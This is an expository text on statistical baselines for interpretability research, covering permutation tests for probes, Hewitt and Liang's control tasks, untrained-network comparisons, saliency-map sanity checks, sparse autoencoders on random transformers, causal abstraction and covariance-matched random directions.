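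Any other choice that depended on the labels must also be repeated for each permutation. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tests whether a classifier can read from a language model's activations how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. It retrains the classifier for each of 1,000 permutations. One test also used the labels to choose the regularization strength (the penalty on large weights), so it repeats that choice for every permutation. The same applies to picking the best layer, which a later section covers.

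Shuffling the labels can show that a seemingly good score is weak evidence. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies probes to a model of brain recordings and scores them by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, where chance is 0.5. But when the probe was retrained on each of 100 shuffles of the participants' labels, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine were at least as high as the original, giving a p-value of 0.099. A probe for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, which no shuffle matched.

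### Why rejection is often easy

A network computes its activations from its input, so a probe can usually recover any property that is visible in the words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studies probes that sort questions into six levels of cognitive complexity. A classifier that used only the question's word frequencies was right 73% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. A probe could therefore easily beat shuffled labels even if the model only passed along the question's words and did nothing else with its complexity. With two equally common labels and 1,000 held-out prompts, even 53% accuracy gives a p-value below 0.05.

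*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a shuffled-label test. Its probes predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. Retraining them on shuffled labels lowered the average AUROC to 0.488, and the paper concludes that the probe "is reading the correctness signal, not spurious structure". The test cannot distinguish the two. If the model does better on some medical topics than others, a probe that detects only the topic will also predict correctness, and its AUROC will also drop to chance when it is retrained on shuffled labels.

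### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, sampled in proportion to how common each tag is. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so if "run" is assigned "adverb", it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

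| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scored 97.2%, but the larger probe could memorize nearly everything, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

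Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's two layers differently. Several earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, whose accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe then uses the word to guess its tag. This could explain the first layer's higher accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

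### Why a control task is not a permutation test

A permutation test would shuffle the tags among individual occurrences. "Run" could then be tagged at random as a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next, so nothing a probe memorized would help on held-out text. Linear and larger probes would both fall to about the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, and the test would not show the difference in memorization that the control task measures.

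Selectivity has no null distribution and gives no p-value. Drawing 99 more control tasks would not provide either, because the random draw could never produce the real tags. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but every control task gives it a single tag. If the property is fixed for each word, such as whether it names an animal, permuting the labels among words is a valid permutation test, with each word as a cluster.

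Researchers often confuse shuffled labels with control tasks. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly permutes its targets ten times, averages the results and calls this a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends selectivity but describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs, omitting the requirement that a word keep the same label each time it appears.

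### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. No computation on a sentence can add information about its tags. If every sentence also produces different activations, none is lost, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original text. On this view, a better probe simply gives a better estimate, and there is no reason to prefer a weak one. They also objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so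 selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues instead compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best on fastText left 0.39, so context removed an additional 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so these estimates must result from imperfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how *easily* a probe can extract information.

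Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. A probe's loss equals H(T) − I(T; R) plus a term for how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictor, so a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a well-fitted probe. They also argued that selectivity and the comparison used by Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but this is false when each word always gets the same control label, because activations that identify the word also identify its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions this assumption. In Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments, the two criteria were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, over more than 10,000 probe settings.

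Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave a more useful reply in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original but is less useful, so they measure the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can actually use. To find what a layer adds to a baseline, they train one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second result from the first. With ELMo's input embeddings as the baseline, the first layer added 0.22 bits about parts of speech and the second added 0.20. Comparing each layer directly with the embeddings had given 0.20 and 0.16. The selectivity scores might have suggested that the first layer's lead would reverse, but it only shrank by half.

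### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the original control task, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does for parts of speech. Others adapt it to patterns a probe could exploit in their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control gives each position a single random label, which measures how well a probe can use position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

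A common control for probes on whole prompts is now a classifier that sees only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains such classifiers on single words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and compares its safety probes with the best of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.83 for a classifier based on words and word pairs. Phrases such as "not bad" partly explain the gap, since their meaning depends on how the words combine. Even if a probe beats one text classifier, a better one might match it.

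Adjusting for the text can also remove a finding. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reports that probes separated knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks in all five models. After adjustment for vocabulary, the separation did not reach the planned threshold of p < 0.01 in any model. With only 16 tasks, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

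### When the classes differ in other ways

Shuffling labels freely tests the wrong null hypothesis when the two classes also differ in length, source or date. Suppose a researcher has 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and 90 of the deceptive ones are long but only 10 of the honest ones are. A probe that uses only length is right 90% of the time. A free shuffle spreads the "deceptive" labels about evenly over long and short responses, so the probe's accuracy drops to about 50% and the test rejects the null hypothesis. If the researcher shuffles only among responses of similar length, 90 of the "deceptive" labels stay on long responses in every shuffle. The probe's accuracy then stays at 90%, and the test correctly fails to reject the null hypothesis.

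He, Shen and colleagues (2026) use such a restricted shuffle in *Learning to Read Out*. Their probes sort words into categories, such as animals, based on the weights that a language model uses to score each possible next word. Common words may differ from rare ones for reasons other than category, so the researchers shuffle the labels only within bins of words with similar frequency, length and other such properties. They also train a probe on those properties alone.

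Matching a probe's two training classes on one confound can leave a larger one in place. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The standard training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary user requests. Devbunova matched the two sets on length, trained a probe, and then rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

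When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, so the activations contain something besides format that separates the groups. It may not be awareness of evaluation, because the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset and the ordinary requests from another, and the probe could have learned to recognize the source.

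### A worked case: *Excess Separability*

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to build these concerns into a single test of whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. A probe is trained to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. The probe uses only activations from the question, because activations computed after the answer might reveal whether the model assigns the answer a high probability.

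The nuisance baseline is a second probe, which uses features that cannot reflect the tested model's memory:

- the average of the prompt's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- surface measures such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text.

Excess separability at a layer is the activation probe's accuracy minus the nuisance probe's accuracy. Braun reports this number but does not test it, because simulations showed that it depends on the size of the nuisance probe. As the number of nuisance features rose from 96 to 1,200, the nuisance probe became less accurate, and the false positive rate of a test based on the largest excess across layers rose from 3% to 98.8%.

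The tested statistic instead measures how accuracy changes with depth. It is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero, so the nuisance accuracy cancels out. But differences in the text alone can also become easier or harder to read with depth. Braun estimates this effect by splitting spare reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface, neither of which the model has seen. The statistic is

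T = Σ w(ℓ) × [A(ℓ) − P(ℓ)],

where A(ℓ) is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ on the real comparison, P(ℓ) is its accuracy on this placebo comparison, and w(ℓ) is the weight. In one simulation without contamination, the version without P rejected 71.7% of the time at a nominal 5%, and the corrected version rejected 5%.

Braun's permutations retrain the probe with almost no compute. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, and its held-out predictions are a matrix times the list of labels. The matrix depends on the activations but not on the labels, so multiplying it by shuffled labels gives exactly the predictions of a retrained probe. In a timing test, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, against a projected 1.9 hours for ordinary retraining. This shortcut keeps the penalty strength fixed, so if a researcher tuned it on the real labels, the shuffles do not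 repeat the tuning.

| Comparison | Nuisance accuracy | p-values | p-values with placebo uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia texts from before and after the training cutoff | 0.855–0.856 | no verdict | no verdict |
| Training and validation parts of the same corpus | 0.490–0.521 | 0.94–1.00 | not reported |
| Questions inserted 50 times and questions withheld | 0.508–0.515 | 0.080, 0.210 | 0.221, 0.312 |
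| Questions inserted 7 times and questions withheld | 0.509–0.514 | 0.0075, 0.909 | 0.0745, 0.803 |

The last two rows use models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with randomly selected questions from a benchmark. The only small p-value came from the model with fewer copies, the opposite of what memorization should produce. Braun then re-estimated the placebo with different random splits, and it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled statistics did. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reports no contamination in any comparison.

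### Are the labels exchangeable?

Braun's null hypothesis is that the suspect and reference questions are exchangeable *given the nuisance features*, but the permutations shuffle the labels freely over all the questions. If suspect questions tend to be longer, then under this null hypothesis the labels are exchangeable among questions of the same length, but not between long and short ones. The free shuffle tests a stronger null hypothesis, that the two sets do not differ systematically at all.

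A test of the stated null would shuffle labels only among questions with the same nuisance features. Those features include thousands of character sequences, so hardly any two questions would match. A researcher could instead use the features to estimate each question's probability of being in the suspect set, and draw the shuffled labels using those probabilities. The quality of the test would then depend on how accurate those estimates were. It would also have little power on the Wikipedia texts, where the nuisance features nearly determine the label.

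Braun avoids much of the problem by requiring that nobody could tell the two sets apart from the text alone, and declines to give a verdict on the Wikipedia texts for this reason. If the requirement holds and the model has not seen the suspect questions, the labels are unconditionally exchangeable, so a free shuffle is valid. The requirement holds by design for the deliberately contaminated models, because the inserted questions were chosen at random.

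Braun notes that the p-value of 0.0075 came entirely from the placebo correction. The correction must therefore have changed the real statistic's rank among the shuffled ones, which would not happen if it subtracted the same number from every statistic, real and shuffled. The proof that the rank is uniform no longer applies, because it requires the same calculation on the real and the shuffled data. For the randomly inserted questions, the uncorrected statistic already gave a valid test, which found no significant difference.

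## Untrained networks as the comparison

A probe can often score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones just because the property can be read from the input. To find out what training contributed, a researcher can keep the inputs and labels but randomize the network's weights. If probes on these untrained networks score equally well, the trained network's result is poor evidence that it learned the property.

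### The procedure and its variants

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes one form of this test for all interpretability methods.

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a test statistic, such as a probe's held-out accuracy.
2. Build a network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the random network, including any training, tuning or search.
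4. Do this many times with new random weights, and compute the p-value from the trained network's rank among all the scores, as in a permutation test.

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. They need no training, so the main cost is repeating the analysis.

The researcher also has to decide what to randomize. In the table, *embeddings* are the vectors a language model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved during training.

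| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Redraw all weights | Did training contribute to the result at all? |
| Redraw all weights except the embeddings | Did the layers add anything to what the embeddings already carry? |
| Redraw the weights of some blocks of layers | Does the result depend on what those blocks learned? |
| Use earlier checkpoints | Did the result appear before, with or after the ability it is meant to explain? |
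| Rotate the activations at random | Is the result tied to particular neurons? |

Checkpoints from one training run show a trend but give no p-value, because they are not random draws. Rotating the activations is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because fitting the probe to the rotated activations just rotates its weights to match and leaves its score unchanged.

### Three probing experiments

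An appendix to the paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes predicted whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive, using BERT's activations averaged over the sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

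In the second experiment, probes assigned parts of speech to the words of 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and random layers preserve it.

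The third experiment repeats one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for linear representations of space in language models. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. The random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random weights in every block above them.

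The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the average random network. That number is large because the random networks all scored nearly the same. The trained blocks added little, and most of what the probe decoded from the last layer was already in the embeddings. But the embeddings were also trained, so the model as a whole did learn some geography.

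### Saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this kind of comparison well known. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that supposedly mattered for a network's output. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. Guided BackProp, a variant, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers, which gives cleaner-looking maps.

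Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods rather than the network itself. A method passes their check if its map changes substantially when the weights change. They randomized the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output and ending with every layer random, and compared each new map with the original. The gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided BackProp and from its combination with GradCAM hardly changed at any stage, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

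The results for some other methods depended on the measure of similarity. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over scaled versions of the image, still produced a map with a recognizable bird after several stages of randomization. The map's rank correlation with the original also stayed high when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they took this into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

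Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly permuted labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training set. Such a network has memorized its images without learning any real relation between images and labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain these results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map of the trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do the same. So they designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, a network classified pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the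 espresso for the trained one.

The comparison was mostly by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided BackProp never depends on the weights. On ordinary photographs, though, a user still could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score because it never resembles the original map, so the check favours noisy methods such as gradients. Second, randomizing the top layers leaves the lower layers intact, and their large activations tend to remain influential. For example, suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. A theorem in the paper shows that random weights will make the group with smaller activations contribute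 more at most about 3% of the time.

Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also change little. This argument is a weaker defence of Guided BackProp when every layer is random, since no trained lower layers remain.

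They also found that Guided BackProp did substantially better than the gradient on a different test, which blurs the image regions with the highest values in a map and measures how far the class score drops. They advise using randomization only as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results vary with how one draws the random weights, so even the yes-or-no answer can depend on that choice.

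### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAE researchers often judge a dictionary by whether a language model can explain its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested whether high scores on this measure require a trained network. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 100 features from each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read passages on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. They scored these judgments by AUROC, for which chance is 0.5.

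The study compared five versions of each network:

- the trained network
- a network with all weights redrawn from normal distributions that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the network's actual initial weights, which Pythia's developers had published
- a control, in which the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

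In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. High scores therefore seem to require that a token have the same embedding each time it appears, but not that the network's layers have learned anything. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it.

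The trained network's features differed from those of the untrained and randomized networks. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network was active on the word "papers", and one from a randomized version was active on "tasks", while a feature from the trained network was active on words in phrases about economic development. A feature that is active on one word is easy to explain, so it gets a high score without representing anything abstract.

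Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained networks, but in the randomized networks it was generally lower and did not increase with depth. Only the trained network had a group of features that were active on many different tokens and also had accurate explanations. The explanation score alone did not reveal this difference.

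A random layer can preserve the structure that an SAE looks for. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with weights z, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The result, Wx, is a sum of the same number of directions, with the same weights z, from a new dictionary WD. An SAE trained on Wx can learn this new dictionary. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small simulations a random two-layer network also produced outputs that SAEs could reconstruct from few features. This was true even when the inputs were noise, so random layers may create some of this structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

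Earlier evidence is more favourable to SAEs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in language are rare and often correspond to particular words, such as "serendipitous", whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare. On this view, random networks do well on text because much of the interpretable structure is already in the text.

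This result concerns what an average explanation score can establish. It does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and the researchers explicitly say they are not claiming that. One standard SAE measure is how much of the network's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. This measure can't be compared between trained and random networks, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a different comparison by randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the network.

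### Causal methods

Methods based on interventions can also appear to find a mechanism in a random network. One such method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a sentence introduces two people and then describes one giving something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. A simple algorithm stores one variable, whether the giver was introduced first or second, and answers with the other person's name.

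To test for this algorithm, a researcher picks a part of the activations that might hold the variable and copies it from one sentence's activations into another's. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first trains an *alignment map*, an invertible function that transforms the activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates. The usual method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a linear map that amounts to a rotation.

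Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, random transformers almost surely give different activations for different inputs.

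The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments include them. With a complex enough non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, it exceeded 80% in a small random network. These scores are from examples that the maps were not trained on.

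The activations still contain the whole sentence, so a powerful map can succeed by computing who the giver is itself and placing the answer in the chosen coordinates. Its inverse can then produce whatever activations make the network give the desired output. However, another algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for it.

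Comparing training checkpoints shows how much it matters to restrict the map to a linear one. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the names task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The linear result is better evidence about the network because the linear map's IIA rises as the model learns the task, though it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly.

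*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, tests the linear method on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable for negation and one for the relation between two key words. IIA was 0.952 for the best of three runs on the trained model and between 0.360 and 0.393 on random models. Permuting the algorithm's predicted answers lowered IIA on the trained model to 0.507. The author also randomized the model from the top down, with the intervention at layer 9.

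| Randomized part | Score on the task (F1) | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The post concludes that the method passed, and the gap between 0.952 and 0.393 is hard to dismiss. But the comparison seems to rest on a single random network per setting, which could not give a p-value below 0.5. The post should also have treated the middle rows with more suspicion. A classifier that always gives the same one of two equally common answers gets an F1 of 0.333. With layers 10 and 11 random, the model apparently did this, yet interventions made it agree with the algorithm about 70% of the time. So even a linear map may produce some agreement in a network that cannot do the task.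 In the method's original experiments, IIA on a random network rose to 0.64 when its hidden layer was 256 times as wide as its input.

### From a high score to a learned property

The argument from this test to a claim about a trained network has four steps.

1. If training had no effect on the test statistic, the trained network would score like one of the random networks.
2. It scores higher than almost all of them.
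3. Training therefore raised the score.
4. Training could have raised the score only by teaching the network the claimed property, so the network learned it.

The first step is to assume exchangeability, which holds if the random networks' weights are drawn from the same distribution as the trained network's initial weights. The test then provides the guarantee that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for. When applied to a BERT with random weights, it reports a finding at the 5% threshold at most 5% of the time.

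If the random weights come from a different distribution, that difference alone could produce the gap. For example, Heap and colleagues found that networks with weights redrawn to match the trained weights' variance resembled the trained network more closely than the initial network did, especially in the size of their SAEs' activations. But matching the variance changes the null hypothesis. The comparison then tests whether the arrangement of the trained weights matters, given their overall size, rather than whether training had any effect.

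The null hypothesis is often implausible from the start, because few people believe that training leaves a network's activations unchanged in every relevant way. Rejecting it supports the third step, but the fourth needs a separate argument. Suppose training only makes a layer's activations larger. A probe with a fixed penalty on large weights can then fit the labels more easily, so it will score higher on the trained network than on the random ones even though the trained network has learned nothing about the property. Training could also make a text's topic easier to decode from the activations, which would help a sentiment probe if some topics attract more positive reviews.

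A closer comparison is a trained network that could not have learned the claimed relation, such as Adebayo and colleagues' networks trained on permuted labels. To test whether a language model learned geography from text, a researcher could train copies on text in which each place name is consistently replaced by another chosen at random. The copies would learn grammar and vocabulary as usual, but the text about each name would no longer match that place's true location. This takes far more compute than redrawing weights, because every copy needs its own training run.

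The test also covers only one trained network. Testing a claim about what this kind of training generally produces requires several networks trained from different initial weights. With five trained and five random networks, there are 252 ways to assign the label "trained" to five of the ten, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

If the trained network does not differ significantly from random ones, the input may already have the property and random layers may preserve it. The test statistic may also be insensitive to what training changed, as the explanation scores for SAE features were. Or the test may have too little power. Suppose probe accuracy averages 70% across random networks, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the trained network reaches 76%. If the random scores are normally distributed, about 7% of random networks will score at least that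 high, so the expected p-value is about 0.07. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same gap would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

Adding random networks gives a more precise estimate of that 7% but doesn't make it smaller. To make it smaller, the researcher has to reduce the spread itself. More test prompts help if much of the spread is noise in measuring each network's accuracy. If the spread comes from the weights themselves, keeping the embeddings fixed may help, but the test then answers a narrower question. Reporting the gap in accuracy alongside the p-value lets readers distinguish a small effect from an imprecise comparison.

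A network may also rely on information that random networks preserve equally well. BERT's early layers may use the part-of-speech information they receive from the embeddings, even though a probe predicts part of speech from those layers no better than from a random network. Testing this would require intervening on the trained network, such as by removing the information and measuring how its predictions change.

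## Random directions, random dictionaries and random circuits

Comparing a trained network with untrained ones shows whether training contributed to a result, but many claims concern one object inside a trained network, such as a direction that represents sentiment or a circuit that compares dates. A researcher can test such a claim by comparing the object with random objects of the same kind from the same network, though the hard part is deciding what counts as the same kind. If most random directions push a model towards positive reviews as strongly as the "sentiment direction" does, that effect is no evidence that the direction represents sentiment.

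### What the random object has to match

Adding a longer vector to a network's activations usually changes the output more. A sentiment vector of length 40 will probably change the output more than a random vector of length 1, even if its direction has nothing to do with sentiment, so the two need the same length, or *norm*. Comparisons with random dictionaries and random circuits have similar problems.

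| Claimed object | Property to match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Norm | Longer vectors change the output more |
| Direction in a layer | Covariance of the activations | Most random directions point where activations hardly vary |
| Neuron or SAE feature | Firing frequency, the share of inputs on which it is active | Removing a feature that is active on every token does more damage than removing a rare one |
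| Circuit | Number of connections | A larger circuit keeps more of the network, so it copies the network's behaviour better |

Random directions that match these properties can still give an invalid p-value, because researchers usually fit the claimed direction to data or pick it from thousands of candidates. It is better to generate the random directions with the same procedure. For example, suppose a researcher computes a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activation on negative reviews from the average on positive ones. The researcher can repeatedly shuffle the review labels, recompute the difference and rescale it to the original norm. The resulting directions also follow the covariance of the activations, because they are computed from real activations.

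### Uniform and covariance-matched directions

Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, but its activations vary only within 10 of them, equally in each, and later layers respond only to those 10. A *uniform* random direction, for which every orientation is equally likely, has on average a tenth of its squared length in those 10 dimensions. A *covariance-matched* direction is drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so it lies entirely within those 10 dimensions. If a direction's effect on the output is proportional to its squared length within them, covariance-matched directions have ten times the average effect of uniform ones. A feature with five times the average effect of uniform directions would look important, but it would have only half the average effect of covariance-matched directions.

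This difference changed the interpretation of a finding about GPT-2 small. Replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them changed its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a uniform random direction, so the SAE's errors seemed "pathological". Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, averaged over about 2 million tokens. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched directions. In other layers, the covariance-matched baseline was generally closer to the SAE errors than the uniform baseline was, but the gap varied considerably. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the effect disappears under the new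 baseline, which is too strong for the layers where a gap remained.

A random baseline can also be too demanding. An earlier covariance-matched baseline moved each activation x towards a random activation r, in the direction r − x. Moving in this direction partly erases x, which is a strong intervention. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations, r₁ − r₂, and found that it changed the output less than r − x did. The results were similar whether r₁ and r₂ were real activations or draws from the matched normal distribution.

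Moving activations along SAE features always had more effect than moving them in uniform random directions. Against covariance-matched directions, which are a better baseline, the result depended on the type of SAE and on how many features it used per token. Features from SAEs that used fewer per token had larger effects.

Matching the covariance is not always right. If sentiment accounts for much of the variation in a layer, many covariance-matched directions will point partly along the sentiment direction, which may then fail to beat them for that reason. Beating uniform directions shows that a direction matters more than an arbitrary one, but a researcher needs the covariance-matched baseline to show that it matters more than the variance along it would predict.

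GPT-2 may also respond to structure that neither kind of random direction has. Small changes to a real activation often leave the output almost unchanged, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, copying some of the features' statistical and geometric properties. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler mixtures did, but lacked the plateaus.

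### Are neurons special directions?

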